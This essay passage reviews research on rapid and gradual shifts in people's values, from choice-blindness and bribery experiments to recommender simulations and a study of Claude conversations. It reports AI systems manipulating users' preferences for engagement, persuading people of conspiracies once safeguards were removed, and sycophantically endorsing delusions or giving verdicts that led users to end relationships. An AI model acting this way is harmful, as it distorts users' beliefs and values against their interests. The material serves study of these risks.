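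*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, found that people were more likely to commit severe bribery when they could do so suddenly than when they had to build up to it. In the first of its four studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for public contracts. Some could bribe the official with a private holiday, which guaranteed them the advantage in every later round. Others had to begin with a banquet, which gave them the advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and could then add the holiday. Both routes cost the same in total. Students were much more likely to offer the holiday when it was available immediately, and three more studies, two of them with larger incentives or real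 money, found the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that one large wrong is easier to excuse than a series of them. In their game, the gradual route required two bribes, so a student had to overcome her scruples twice. In Welsh's experiment, each step was a small and familiar temptation. Whether the gradual or the sudden route works better therefore seems to depend on what the person has to do at each step.

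None of these experiments changed what anybody wanted. The students presumably liked money just as much before they cheated, and the researchers only varied their opportunities. The experiments still weaken the assumption that corrupting a person must be done slowly. For example, a swindler might do best by offering Ruth one extraordinary chance to give everything she has to help that same night.

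### Opinions that somebody else changed

Choice-blindness experiments come closer to value corruption, because people may adopt a view that a researcher has secretly substituted for their own. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), researchers asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with twelve moral statements, some about current disputes such as government surveillance of email. When a participant turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came off and stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing versions of the statements with the opposite meaning next to her original ratings. The researchers then asked her to read some answers aloud and explain them.

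Participants corrected only 47% of the reversed answers, even counting those who claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. Of the 160 people, 69% accepted at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. People missed fewer reversals when they felt strongly about the answer, but they still missed 31% when they had chosen the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching reversals than anyone else.

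During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, the same laboratory tried to change people's voting intentions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked people how they intended to vote and for their views on twelve issues that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. These people corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. When the researchers added up the answers, 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposing coalition. Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 15.9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale in the direction of the false answers. The average was 1.7 millimetres among 47 people whose answers had not been altered.

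The paper's headline figure is that up to 48% of voters were open to changing sides, but this includes people who were undecided both before and after. More strikingly, 10% switched firmly from one coalition to the other and 19% went from a definite choice to none. The researchers revealed the trick straight afterwards, so nobody knows how many would have voted differently.

#### How long the false answers lasted

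In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers, mostly young people at a Swedish university, to mark their views on political proposals on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers again, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. The researchers waited a week before telling them about the alterations. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a repeat had 232.

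The table shows how often people's new ratings were on the opposite side from their original ones. The row for all altered answers combines the published figures for accepted and corrected answers, and the last row divides that combined figure by the figure for untouched answers.

| Answers now on the opposite side | First experiment, minutes later | A week later | Repeat, minutes later | A week later |
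|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| All altered answers | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |
| Untouched | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The effect looks largest among the altered answers that people accepted, but these are a biased sample. People tended to accept changes to opinions they had held with less confidence, some of which might have changed anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones avoids this problem, since the tablet chose at random which ones to alter.

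The last row shows a low measured likelihood ratio for a sudden reversal as a sign of manipulation. A few minutes after the trick, people were three or four times as likely to have changed sides on an altered question as on an untouched one. A week later, they were about twice as likely. If 1% of a person's opinions had been tampered with, a ratio of 2 would raise the probability that a flipped opinion was one of them to about 2%. The ratio is low partly because about half the attempts failed and people often changed sides without being manipulated.

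Ruth's case should be easier to recognise than a single flipped opinion because she reversed several settled habits at once. A caller with a purpose also pushes many choices in the same direction, whereas the tablet altered two answers at random. But her caller can keep calling, while these participants heard the false version of their views only once.

#### Asking for reasons

Half the participants only had to confirm each displayed answer, and the other half also had to explain it. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who only confirmed it moved about 17 millimetres towards it on the 100-millimetre scale, and those who also explained it moved about 10 millimetres further. The people who explained it had no real reasons for a view that wasn't theirs, so they made some up and were then influenced by what they had said.

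This complicates the advice to ask people why they have changed, which Keswani and colleagues gave after their kidney survey. If the caller has just put an idea into Ruth's head, asking her to defend it might strengthen her belief in it. But participants who had to explain themselves also corrected slightly more of the false answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the repeat), although that difference could be chance. Across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, asking for reasons made no reliable difference. It might be safer to ask Ruth what would change her mind, or what she would have said about the group a month ago, because neither question invites her to argue for the idea.

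In the repeat experiment, people who scored better on a short test of careful reasoning corrected more answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not. An assistant should probably not assume that someone is hard to manipulate because she cares a lot about the subject.

#### Mixed results elsewhere

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) ran the procedure in Argentina, in person and online, and did not find the effect on voting intentions. People were less confident in altered answers than in untouched ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. Some part of the original opinion seems to survive, so a drop in confidence that comes with a new view might be a better sign of corruption than the new view alone. However, someone still getting used to a new belief would show the same drop.

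In the United States, false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to the candidate they opposed. *Depolarizing American voters* says only that this works "at least momentarily" and notes that the feedback was flattering, since it suggested that people were open-minded. People told they were indecisive might have resisted the feedback.

#### What a learning system does with swapped choices

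The same trick works on people whose choices train AI systems. In *Aligning to Illusions*, fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

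The paper also tested how such errors affect a *reward model*, the part of a training system that learns to score answers from people's choices. When the researcher reversed 10% of the choices at random, the usual accuracy measure fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Between a sixth and a third of the choices had to be wrong before the reward signal fell by half. When 50% were wrong, using the model to pick the best of several answers was no better than picking at random, yet the model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers increased.

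Errors did far more damage on close calls than on clear ones, and people are also easiest to mislead about choices they don't feel strongly about. Statistical tests could detect even the 10% corruption, but they needed several trained models or one known to be clean. An assistant that learns from Ruth's choices has the same difficulty. It could check her new preferences against her old ones only if it had kept a copy of the old ones and had reason to trust that copy.

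### Rapid change through argument

A person may also change her mind quickly because somebody has given her good reasons. The best-known recent example is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had persuaded them. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model instructed to argue against that evidence, while others talked to it about something unrelated.

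Participants' belief in the chosen theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false. Few people would call these participants corrupted, since they had heard true and relevant facts and could answer back. Yet a detector that tracked their beliefs would have recorded an abrupt, lasting change in a direction that someone else had chosen in advance.

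False arguments can work just as fast. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it. If true and false arguments move people equally far in a single conversation, an observer can't tell from the speed of the change which kind a person heard.

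In the same research, instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A false conclusion is harder to support with true statements, so the statements are worth checking. Ruth's assistant would learn more by finding out whether the caller's claims about her grandson are true than by timing how quickly she came to believe them.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and checked the accuracy of the models' claims. Models persuaded best when they packed their messages with factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A listener impressed by the number of facts in an argument may therefore be responding to something that should make her cautious.

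#### A benchmark for good influence

Most conversations with AI models are not attempts to persuade anyone. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied how such conversations influence people and proposed a way to judge whether that influence is legitimate. Their standard is the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced information, let them question competing experts and discuss the issues in small groups, and then ask for their views again. Hewitt and colleagues reason that people who disagree about politics can still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind.

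Researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six AI models and one of twelve topics. The topics covered 65 proposals that earlier deliberative polls had collected data on. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The discussions lasted about ten minutes. Afterwards, 44% of those who discussed their topic said the model had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on political questions and 1.30 on questions about AI, although some of that must be ordinary noise.

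The models tended to shift average opinion on each proposal in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. The conversations about travel showed no such pattern, so discussing the issue, and not just talking to a chatbot, seems to have caused the shifts. The six models had very similar effects. However, the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on average, while the AI conversations left it practically unchanged.

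This idea is promising because it compares a process nobody is sure about with one that most people trust. It resembles the reference policy in Kanwal and Tran's rule, but here the reference data exist. However, it compares only where people ended up, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that two processes can produce the same result by different mechanisms. A dishonest persuader who knew the poll results could reproduce them with lies. The comparison also works only for averages over many people, so it could show that a model has a healthy influence on the public in general without showing whether it had misled any one participant. It can't be applied to Ruth's decision about her savings, because nobody has held a deliberative poll on that question.

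A preference shift must be large as well as fast to serve as a warning sign. A shift of one point in ten after a single conversation is fast, but too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. A detector based on sudden shifts would therefore miss many rapid influences for the same reason it misses slow ones.

### Small pushes repeated

If one conversation has a small effect, many might add up. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested a simple version of this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, with 1,401 participants across several experiments. In one, people saw a group of faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They leaned slightly towards "sad", and an AI model trained on their answers leaned that way much more strongly.

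New participants then made the same judgements, saw the model's answers and could revise their own. As the session went on, they leaned further towards "sad", even in the answers they gave before seeing the model's. Participants who saw other people's judgements instead showed no such shift, partly because people's biases were weaker and noisier. No single trial changed anyone much, so the change was gradual within the experiment. But it took only one session, so it would look sudden to an assistant that reviews its principal's choices once a week.

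Whether a change counts as abrupt therefore depends on how often preferences are measured. The yearly surveys of parents and widows missed rapid changes between interviews, and a weekly log could make the effect of an evening's steady persuasion look like a single jump. More frequent measurement would show the gradual change, but each comparison would be based on fewer choices and therefore be noisier.

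Judging faces is also very different from deciding whom to love or what to give away. Longer trials of chatbot use have not filled this gap in the evidence. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week randomised trial with 981 people that measured loneliness, social contact and dependence on the chatbot, but not changes in what the participants valued. Dependence matters for capture, but a person can come to rely on a chatbot without wanting anything new.

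### Observers who see a true self in changes they like

To measure how well any sign identifies corrupted people, someone has to decide who is corrupted. In an experiment, the researchers know from their records who received the influence. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to judge who has been corrupted, and their judgement depends on whether they approve of the result.

In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described people whose behaviour had changed and asked participants how far the new behaviour reflected the person's true self, the one "deep inside". Participants were more likely to see the true self in a change for the better, such as ceasing to mistreat others, than in a change for the worse, such as starting to mistreat them.

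That pattern might be harmless if everyone agreed about what is better. But when the researchers used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently, each group tended to see the true self in the behaviour that fitted its own values. In a further study, this bias did not depend on whether the behaviour came from beliefs or feelings, so people were not applying a general rule such as "feelings are more authentic than principles".

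The parents who went to court in the 1970s may have been doing this when they said that the Church had replaced their real children. The jurors who could not believe that Robert Kaufmann really wanted to leave his money to Walter Weiss may have been doing it too. Such observers are not always wrong. A daughter who says that her mother "isn't herself" may have noticed fear or confusion that isn't recorded in any log. The bias is a reason to ask her what she has seen, and to give less weight to her view of what her mother is really like.

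Biased labels could also make sudden change look like a much better warning sign than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers look at 1,000 changes in people's values, 500 of them abrupt. Abruptness has nothing to do with corruption in this example, and the reviewers dislike half of the abrupt changes and half of the gradual ones. If they label a change corrupt only when it is both abrupt and unwelcome, they will label 250 changes corrupt, all of them abrupt. Only 250 of the other 750 changes, or one in three, will be abrupt.

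Anyone who trained a detector on these labels would calculate a likelihood ratio of 3 for a sign that carries no information. Adding reviewers with the same habits would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The labels would have to come from people who had investigated how each change came about, preferably without knowing how fast it happened or what the person now wanted.

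## AI systems: simulations and records of real use

Preference shifts are easier to label in a simulation because the programmer decides what the invented users want and how outside influence changes it. Researchers therefore know whose preferences an AI system altered, though they must still judge whether the alteration was legitimate. Records of real AI use involve real people and real stakes, but researchers usually see only a small part of each person's life.

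### Predicting how a recommender will change its users

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products people see, and companies usually judge these systems by engagement, such as clicks. A system that plans far ahead therefore has an incentive to change its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to detect such changes before a company releases a new recommender.

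The method starts with records of what earlier recommenders offered users and what those users chose. The researchers train a neural network on these records to estimate each user's preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they score the network on how well its estimates predict the user's next choice, using a formula like the one for the chess club and the choir. They can then simulate a new recommender. The network estimates what a user wants, the recommender offers some items, the simulated user picks one, and that choice becomes part of the history for the next round.

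The next step is to compare these simulated preferences with a set that the designers consider safe. If *u*ₜ stands for the user's preferences at time *t* and *x*ₜ for the item she picks, her enjoyment of it is *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ. The distance from the safe preferences is

*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where the sum runs over time and E means the average over chance. In words, *D* is how much more she enjoys her picks than she would have if her preferences had developed safely. Carroll and colleagues used two safe comparisons. One was the user's original preferences. The other was the preferences she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random, which they call "natural" shifts. They then trained recommenders to suit the user's current, original and natural preferences, with equal weight on each.

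They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. Users in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, so shifting users' preferences there increased engagement. The table gives the scores of recommenders that looked one step ahead and recommenders that planned for the long term.

| Recommender | Fit with current preferences | Fit with original preferences | Fit with natural preferences | Total |
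|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender moved users into one small region of the circle. They enjoyed what it offered, but it was worth nothing by their original tastes. The penalty kept them much closer to where they had started. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by 30%, which might matter to a company. The totals are also less impressive than they look, because the penalised recommenders were maximising the same three quantities that make up the total.

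A real company would have to rely on the network's estimates, since it could not look up its users' true preferences. Among long-term recommenders trained on those estimates, the one with the penalty still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the one without it. The network ranked the two correctly, but it badly underestimated the harm, putting the worse recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

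*D* does not measure how sudden a change is. Suppose a user ends up one unit away from her safe preferences after ten steps. If she jumped there at the first step, her gaps from them at each step add up to 10. If she moved evenly, they add up to 5.5, and if she jumped at the last step, they add up to 1. The two jumps are equally sudden, but the early one counts ten times as much as the late one.

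### The choice of a safe comparison

The method depends on a good definition of safety. A recommender that scored well against people's original preferences would keep them as they were, so the student who found classical music dull would go on finding it dull. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use as their standard the path of someone who could take in everything available and decide freely how to develop. Nobody has data on such a person, so they use random recommendations instead.

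Random recommendations follow no strategy, but they still reflect whatever is most common in the catalogue. In the simulation, users who saw random items also drifted, but away from the region where the other recommenders pushed users. Calling that drift natural doesn't explain why it deserves more trust. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the reasoning promising but the execution lacking, because some people welcome the changes that recommenders cause. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

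The results also depend on simulated users. The researchers chose the rule by which these users changed, and deliberately designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. The method couldn't help Ruth's assistant either, because the network learns from records of what a system showed people, and her caller leaves no such record.

### Eight ways to serve a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework, which includes the case of Bob and the conspiracy material, addresses which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. They say that an AI influences someone if her preferences develop differently from how they would have if it had done nothing. By this definition, good teaching and manipulation both count as influence, however quickly the preferences change. They examined eight rules for choosing which preferences to serve and found a serious problem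 with each.

| What the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Her preferences at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Her preferences at the start | It can lock her in, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
| The preferences she would have developed without the AI | It can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her badly |
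| Her current preferences, without altering how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her current preferences, one step ahead | Quick manipulation can still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designers judge correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it may still change her |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, leaving none worse served than if it did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

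An AI that serves a person's starting preferences may still have reason to do things that change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and no longer wants it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him despite his new preferences because it is still serving his original ambition.

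Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that changing someone reduces an AI's reward by *c* points once, then increases it by *g* points at every later step. The AI recovers the loss after *c*/*g* steps, so a system with a long enough horizon will favour the change. Carroll and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple class of cases. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, but it can encourage clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

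Short horizons remove some of the slow manipulation that a shift detector is most likely to miss, but they leave some of the quick kind. Slow change can also still occur. In the 2022 simulation, the recommender that looked only one step ahead moved its users in the same direction as the long-term one, though less strongly.

Carroll and colleagues' own attempt at a solution is the rule that no possible version of the person may be worse served than if the system did nothing. The rule protects Bob because, by his original preferences, showing him conspiracy material is worse than doing nothing. But it also lets every version of a person veto an action, including versions that only manipulation could create. It would forbid Ruth's assistant from warning her about the caller, because a Ruth who had fallen under his influence would object.

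All eight rules face the same dilemma. If a rule lets some of a person's preferences outweigh others, the AI may do harm by the standards of the outweighed preferences. If the rule lets none be outweighed, the AI can do very little when preferences seriously conflict. The examples show that each of these rules can fail, but not that every possible rule must. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help changing friends and relatives acceptably without a theory of how to do it. But their analysis assumes that the AI knows exactly what people want and how that will change, so a real assistant would have a harder task.

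### Tests that look at the influence itself

Alignment researchers have also suggested a test based on the AI's aims. Suppose an AI is scored on how well it satisfies Bob's desires, and it can also change those desires. It would do best by giving him whichever desires are easiest to satisfy. Now suppose its designers change the scoring so that a contented gardener scores slightly higher than a contented conspiracy theorist. If that change would turn Bob into a gardener, his final values depend more on the AI's aims than on anything about him. An AI that was honestly learning what he wanted would leave him with much the same values under either scoring.

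For Ruth, the test is whether she would now want to fund a different group if the caller had worked for that one. She probably would if he is a swindler who would make up a story for any group, but probably not if she is giving because the research concerns the disease that killed her sister.

This test is hard to apply because it needs more than one version of the same history. Researchers can rerun a history with simulated users, but Ruth can't live through the month again with a different caller. With real people, researchers can give AI systems different aims and assign people to them at random, as in the experiment where GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories. The side the researchers chose mattered less when the model had to stick to accurate claims, which is some support for the test.

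The test can also flag harmless influence and miss corruption. A piano teacher who loves Bach will probably produce pupils who love Bach, and few people would call them corrupted. An AI could pass by making Bob agree to anything, since he would be equally compliant whatever its aims were.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) looks instead at how people regard changes in their own preferences. A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have, such as the wish to be rid of a prejudice. A *preference-change preference* is about how one's preferences change. For example, someone might be glad for her tastes to change through study, but not through messages too brief for her to notice. Ammann's criterion is whether a person could steer the change, whereas a criterion based on preference-change preferences is whether she accepts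 changing in that way, so a conversion that nobody could have stopped could still meet it.

Franklin and colleagues don't assume that people always want to decide calmly, with full information and plenty of time. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and a rule that automatically distrusted sudden, passionate changes would override their wishes. But accepting such changes could fail someone who had always hated being rushed.

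To use this test, Ruth's assistant would need to know how she feels about different ways of changing, preferably from something she said before the caller could influence her answer. She might have said three years ago that nobody should ever hurry her over money, but that she would want to be free to rearrange her life if she became seriously ill. The assistant would also need to know how the present change came about, and a log of her choices contains neither piece of information. Even a clear past instruction would not settle everything, because Ruth, like Alice with her diet, might sincerely want to take it back.

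Ashton and Franklin suggest collecting some of this information as people use a system. A recommender could show a woman its inference that she likes 1970s musicals and ask whether it is right. If she says no, the system could treat her recent viewing as an anomaly rather than a drastic change in her preferences. That might prevent false alarms when a guest has borrowed her account. Asking her would be less reliable against manipulation, since people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted and defended answers that weren't theirs.

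Ashton and Franklin also want recommenders to get consent before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. They concede that a recommender could evade this requirement by first changing people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but note that a chronic illness can alter them, which matters if Ruth's diagnosis is real.

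### Combining several limits

Kanwal and Tran treat the problem as one of control, in which an AI may pursue a person's well-being only along paths that stay within set limits. Besides their caps on influence, they propose limits on four other things:

- conflict between the person's short-term wants and longer-term values
- her dissatisfaction, at the end, with how things went
- errors in the factual beliefs that shape her preferences
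- the loss of future options while the AI is unsure what she wants

The rule for factual beliefs is that the expected error at the next step must be no larger than the current error. This rule would count against the lie Ruth's caller told about her grandson, whether she came to believe it in a night or a year, provided that the assistant had reliable evidence about the missing money. The rule covers only facts, so a caller who relied on loneliness and said nothing false would not break it.

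Kanwal and Tran measure final dissatisfaction by the preferences the person has at the end, so a thorough manipulator could stay within the limit on dissatisfaction by making her content. Using several limits together helps, because a manipulator who won Ruth's approval by lying would still break the rule about facts. But the proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it doesn't say how to measure these quantities or how strict the limits should be. Kanwal and Tran also point out that how a person would have developed without intervention is a poor standard for someone already on a harmful path, as in addiction.

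### A week of conversations with Claude

Records of chatbot use come closer to Ruth's situation, because people discuss their families, money and fears with these systems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations, then summarized groups of similar ones.

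The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's view of reality, lead her to hand over moral judgements to the AI, or lead her to let it make decisions that should express her own values. Transcripts seldom show what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Handing over moral judgements is the closest of these to value corruption. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude whether their partners were manipulating them. Claude gave confident verdicts, and some people ended their relationships as a result.

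Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three severe problems, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in severe form in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

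These figures measure how many conversations carry a risk, so they can't be read as the share of people whose values have been corrupted. The published rate of severe cases is consistent with very different numbers of affected users. Suppose everyone has 300 conversations a year. If severe cases were spread among users at random, about 20% of users would have at least one during the year. If they all came from users whose every conversation was severe, only 0.076% of users would be affected.

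Errors in the AI's ratings could also matter. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so large disagreements were rare, but this doesn't show how often the AI rated a moderate conversation as severe. If it had wrongly rated 0.05% of all conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

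#### Whether the changes were sudden

The three problems developed differently within conversations. The risk that Claude would distort someone's view of reality usually grew as the conversation went on. In one group, people began by suspecting that somebody was watching them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude agreed that ordinary technical faults and coincidences were evidence, and the suspicion grew into an elaborate conspiracy. The change was gradual from message to message, but the summaries don't record how long it took. Fifty exchanges might fit into one evening, and the change would then look sudden in a weekly log.

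People who handed over moral judgements or decisions to Claude usually asked for the same kind of verdict or script throughout the conversation, so a test for sudden shifts would have found nothing. Some were probably just asking for advice. Others may have come to depend on Claude long before the conversation began, in which case the transcript would not show the change.

The study could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it has no record of what people wanted before they opened the chat or what they did a month later. A man who seemed to become convinced of a conspiracy in an hour might have believed in it for years and only gradually admitted it to Claude.

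Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people had sent messages written by Claude and immediately regretted it. The researchers detected no cases of distorted value judgements in the December conversations. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the method relied on people recognising the problem and saying so in the same conversation, and a person whose values have changed thoroughly may have no regrets.

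User ratings are no better as a safeguard. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs did too. Ratings were lower for conversations with signs of distorted values or actions, probably because those signs often included regret.

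Among the rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, potentially harmful ones became more common over time, especially from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. The rise took several months, so the release alone can't explain it. Different people may have been giving ratings by the end, or the same people may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave outside researchers results from more recent conversations. It analysed about 250,000 conversations each for teams at Stanford and Oxford, and the same number of coding sessions for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each sample came from a fixed period in April and May. METR's period included the release of a new model, so METR could compare use before and after. That comparison can show a change in how people use the tool, but detecting a change in someone's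 values would require records of the same person's earlier and later choices.

When it presented the December study, Anthropic said that AI's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may be true, but the study rated potential harm and did not measure how often people were better off.

### Delusions during chatbot use

Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 article in the journal *JMIR Mental Health* that links long periods of chatbot use to delusional beliefs and real-world harm. In their own study, they found conversations in which Claude told people that they really were prophets, gods or the targets of organised surveillance. The study was not clinical, so it can't establish how many of these people were ill or whether Claude contributed to an illness.

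A chatbot could plausibly make a delusion worse by agreeing with it, which would explain why the delusions in these conversations grow more elaborate. The same pattern could also appear if the person was already becoming ill and wanted someone to talk to. A clinician with the patient's full chat history could find the first mention of the belief and see whether the patient or the chatbot raised it. The belief might be older than that, so relatives' memories and medical records would still matter.

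Clinical reports also start with people who have become ill, so, like the surveys of former group members, they can't supply a likelihood ratio.

### Recommenders outside the laboratory

The best evidence on whether recommenders and social media change real people comes from randomised experiments. Kanwal and Tran describe one in which Facebook shifted the emotions that 689,003 people expressed by altering what they saw. In another, before the 2018 American elections, people who lost access to Facebook consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

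Random assignment makes it likely that Facebook caused these differences. But Kanwal and Tran report the results as averages, which don't show how much any one person changed. Emotions and news consumption are also only indirect evidence of values. A person who reads less news after leaving Facebook may care about politics as much as before but come across it less.

Audits of recommenders can show what a system suggests, but finding out whether viewers came to want that material requires studying the viewers. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alfano and colleagues, which found that recommenders built for engagement can lead people to extremist content. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders cause unwanted or manipulative preference shifts in practice.

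Kanwal and Tran open their paper with the claim that YouTube can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend. They offer this as an illustration, not a finding. The claim is plausible, and if true, it would be another example of rapid change that may be harmless. To test it, researchers would need records of the listener's choices from before the weekend and from some months after it.

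### Monitoring the same people over time

Sharma and colleagues recommend that future research follow people across several sessions, interview them, and try monitoring conversations as they happen. Their own system compares each conversation with fixed descriptions of worrying behaviour and has no baseline for the individual, so it does not detect shifts. It can still be useful without a baseline, just as a bank clerk can notice that a customer is taking orders over the phone even on the customer's first visit.

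They also suggest that assistants could periodically check in with users, and that an assistant that remembered someone's values might be less likely to distort them. Ruth's assistant could use such a memory to detect that her new instructions conflict with what she told it a year ago. But if it always gave the remembered values priority, it would lock her into them, like a system that serves only her starting preferences.

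To date a change in someone's values, a monitor would need a long and intimate record of her choices. The December study avoided keeping one by analysing conversations separately. The people the monitor was meant to guard against could also use this record. Dai pointed out that a manipulator can check whether a target has started to do what he wants. If Ruth's caller got access to the monitor, he could learn from its alarms when his calls were beginning to work.
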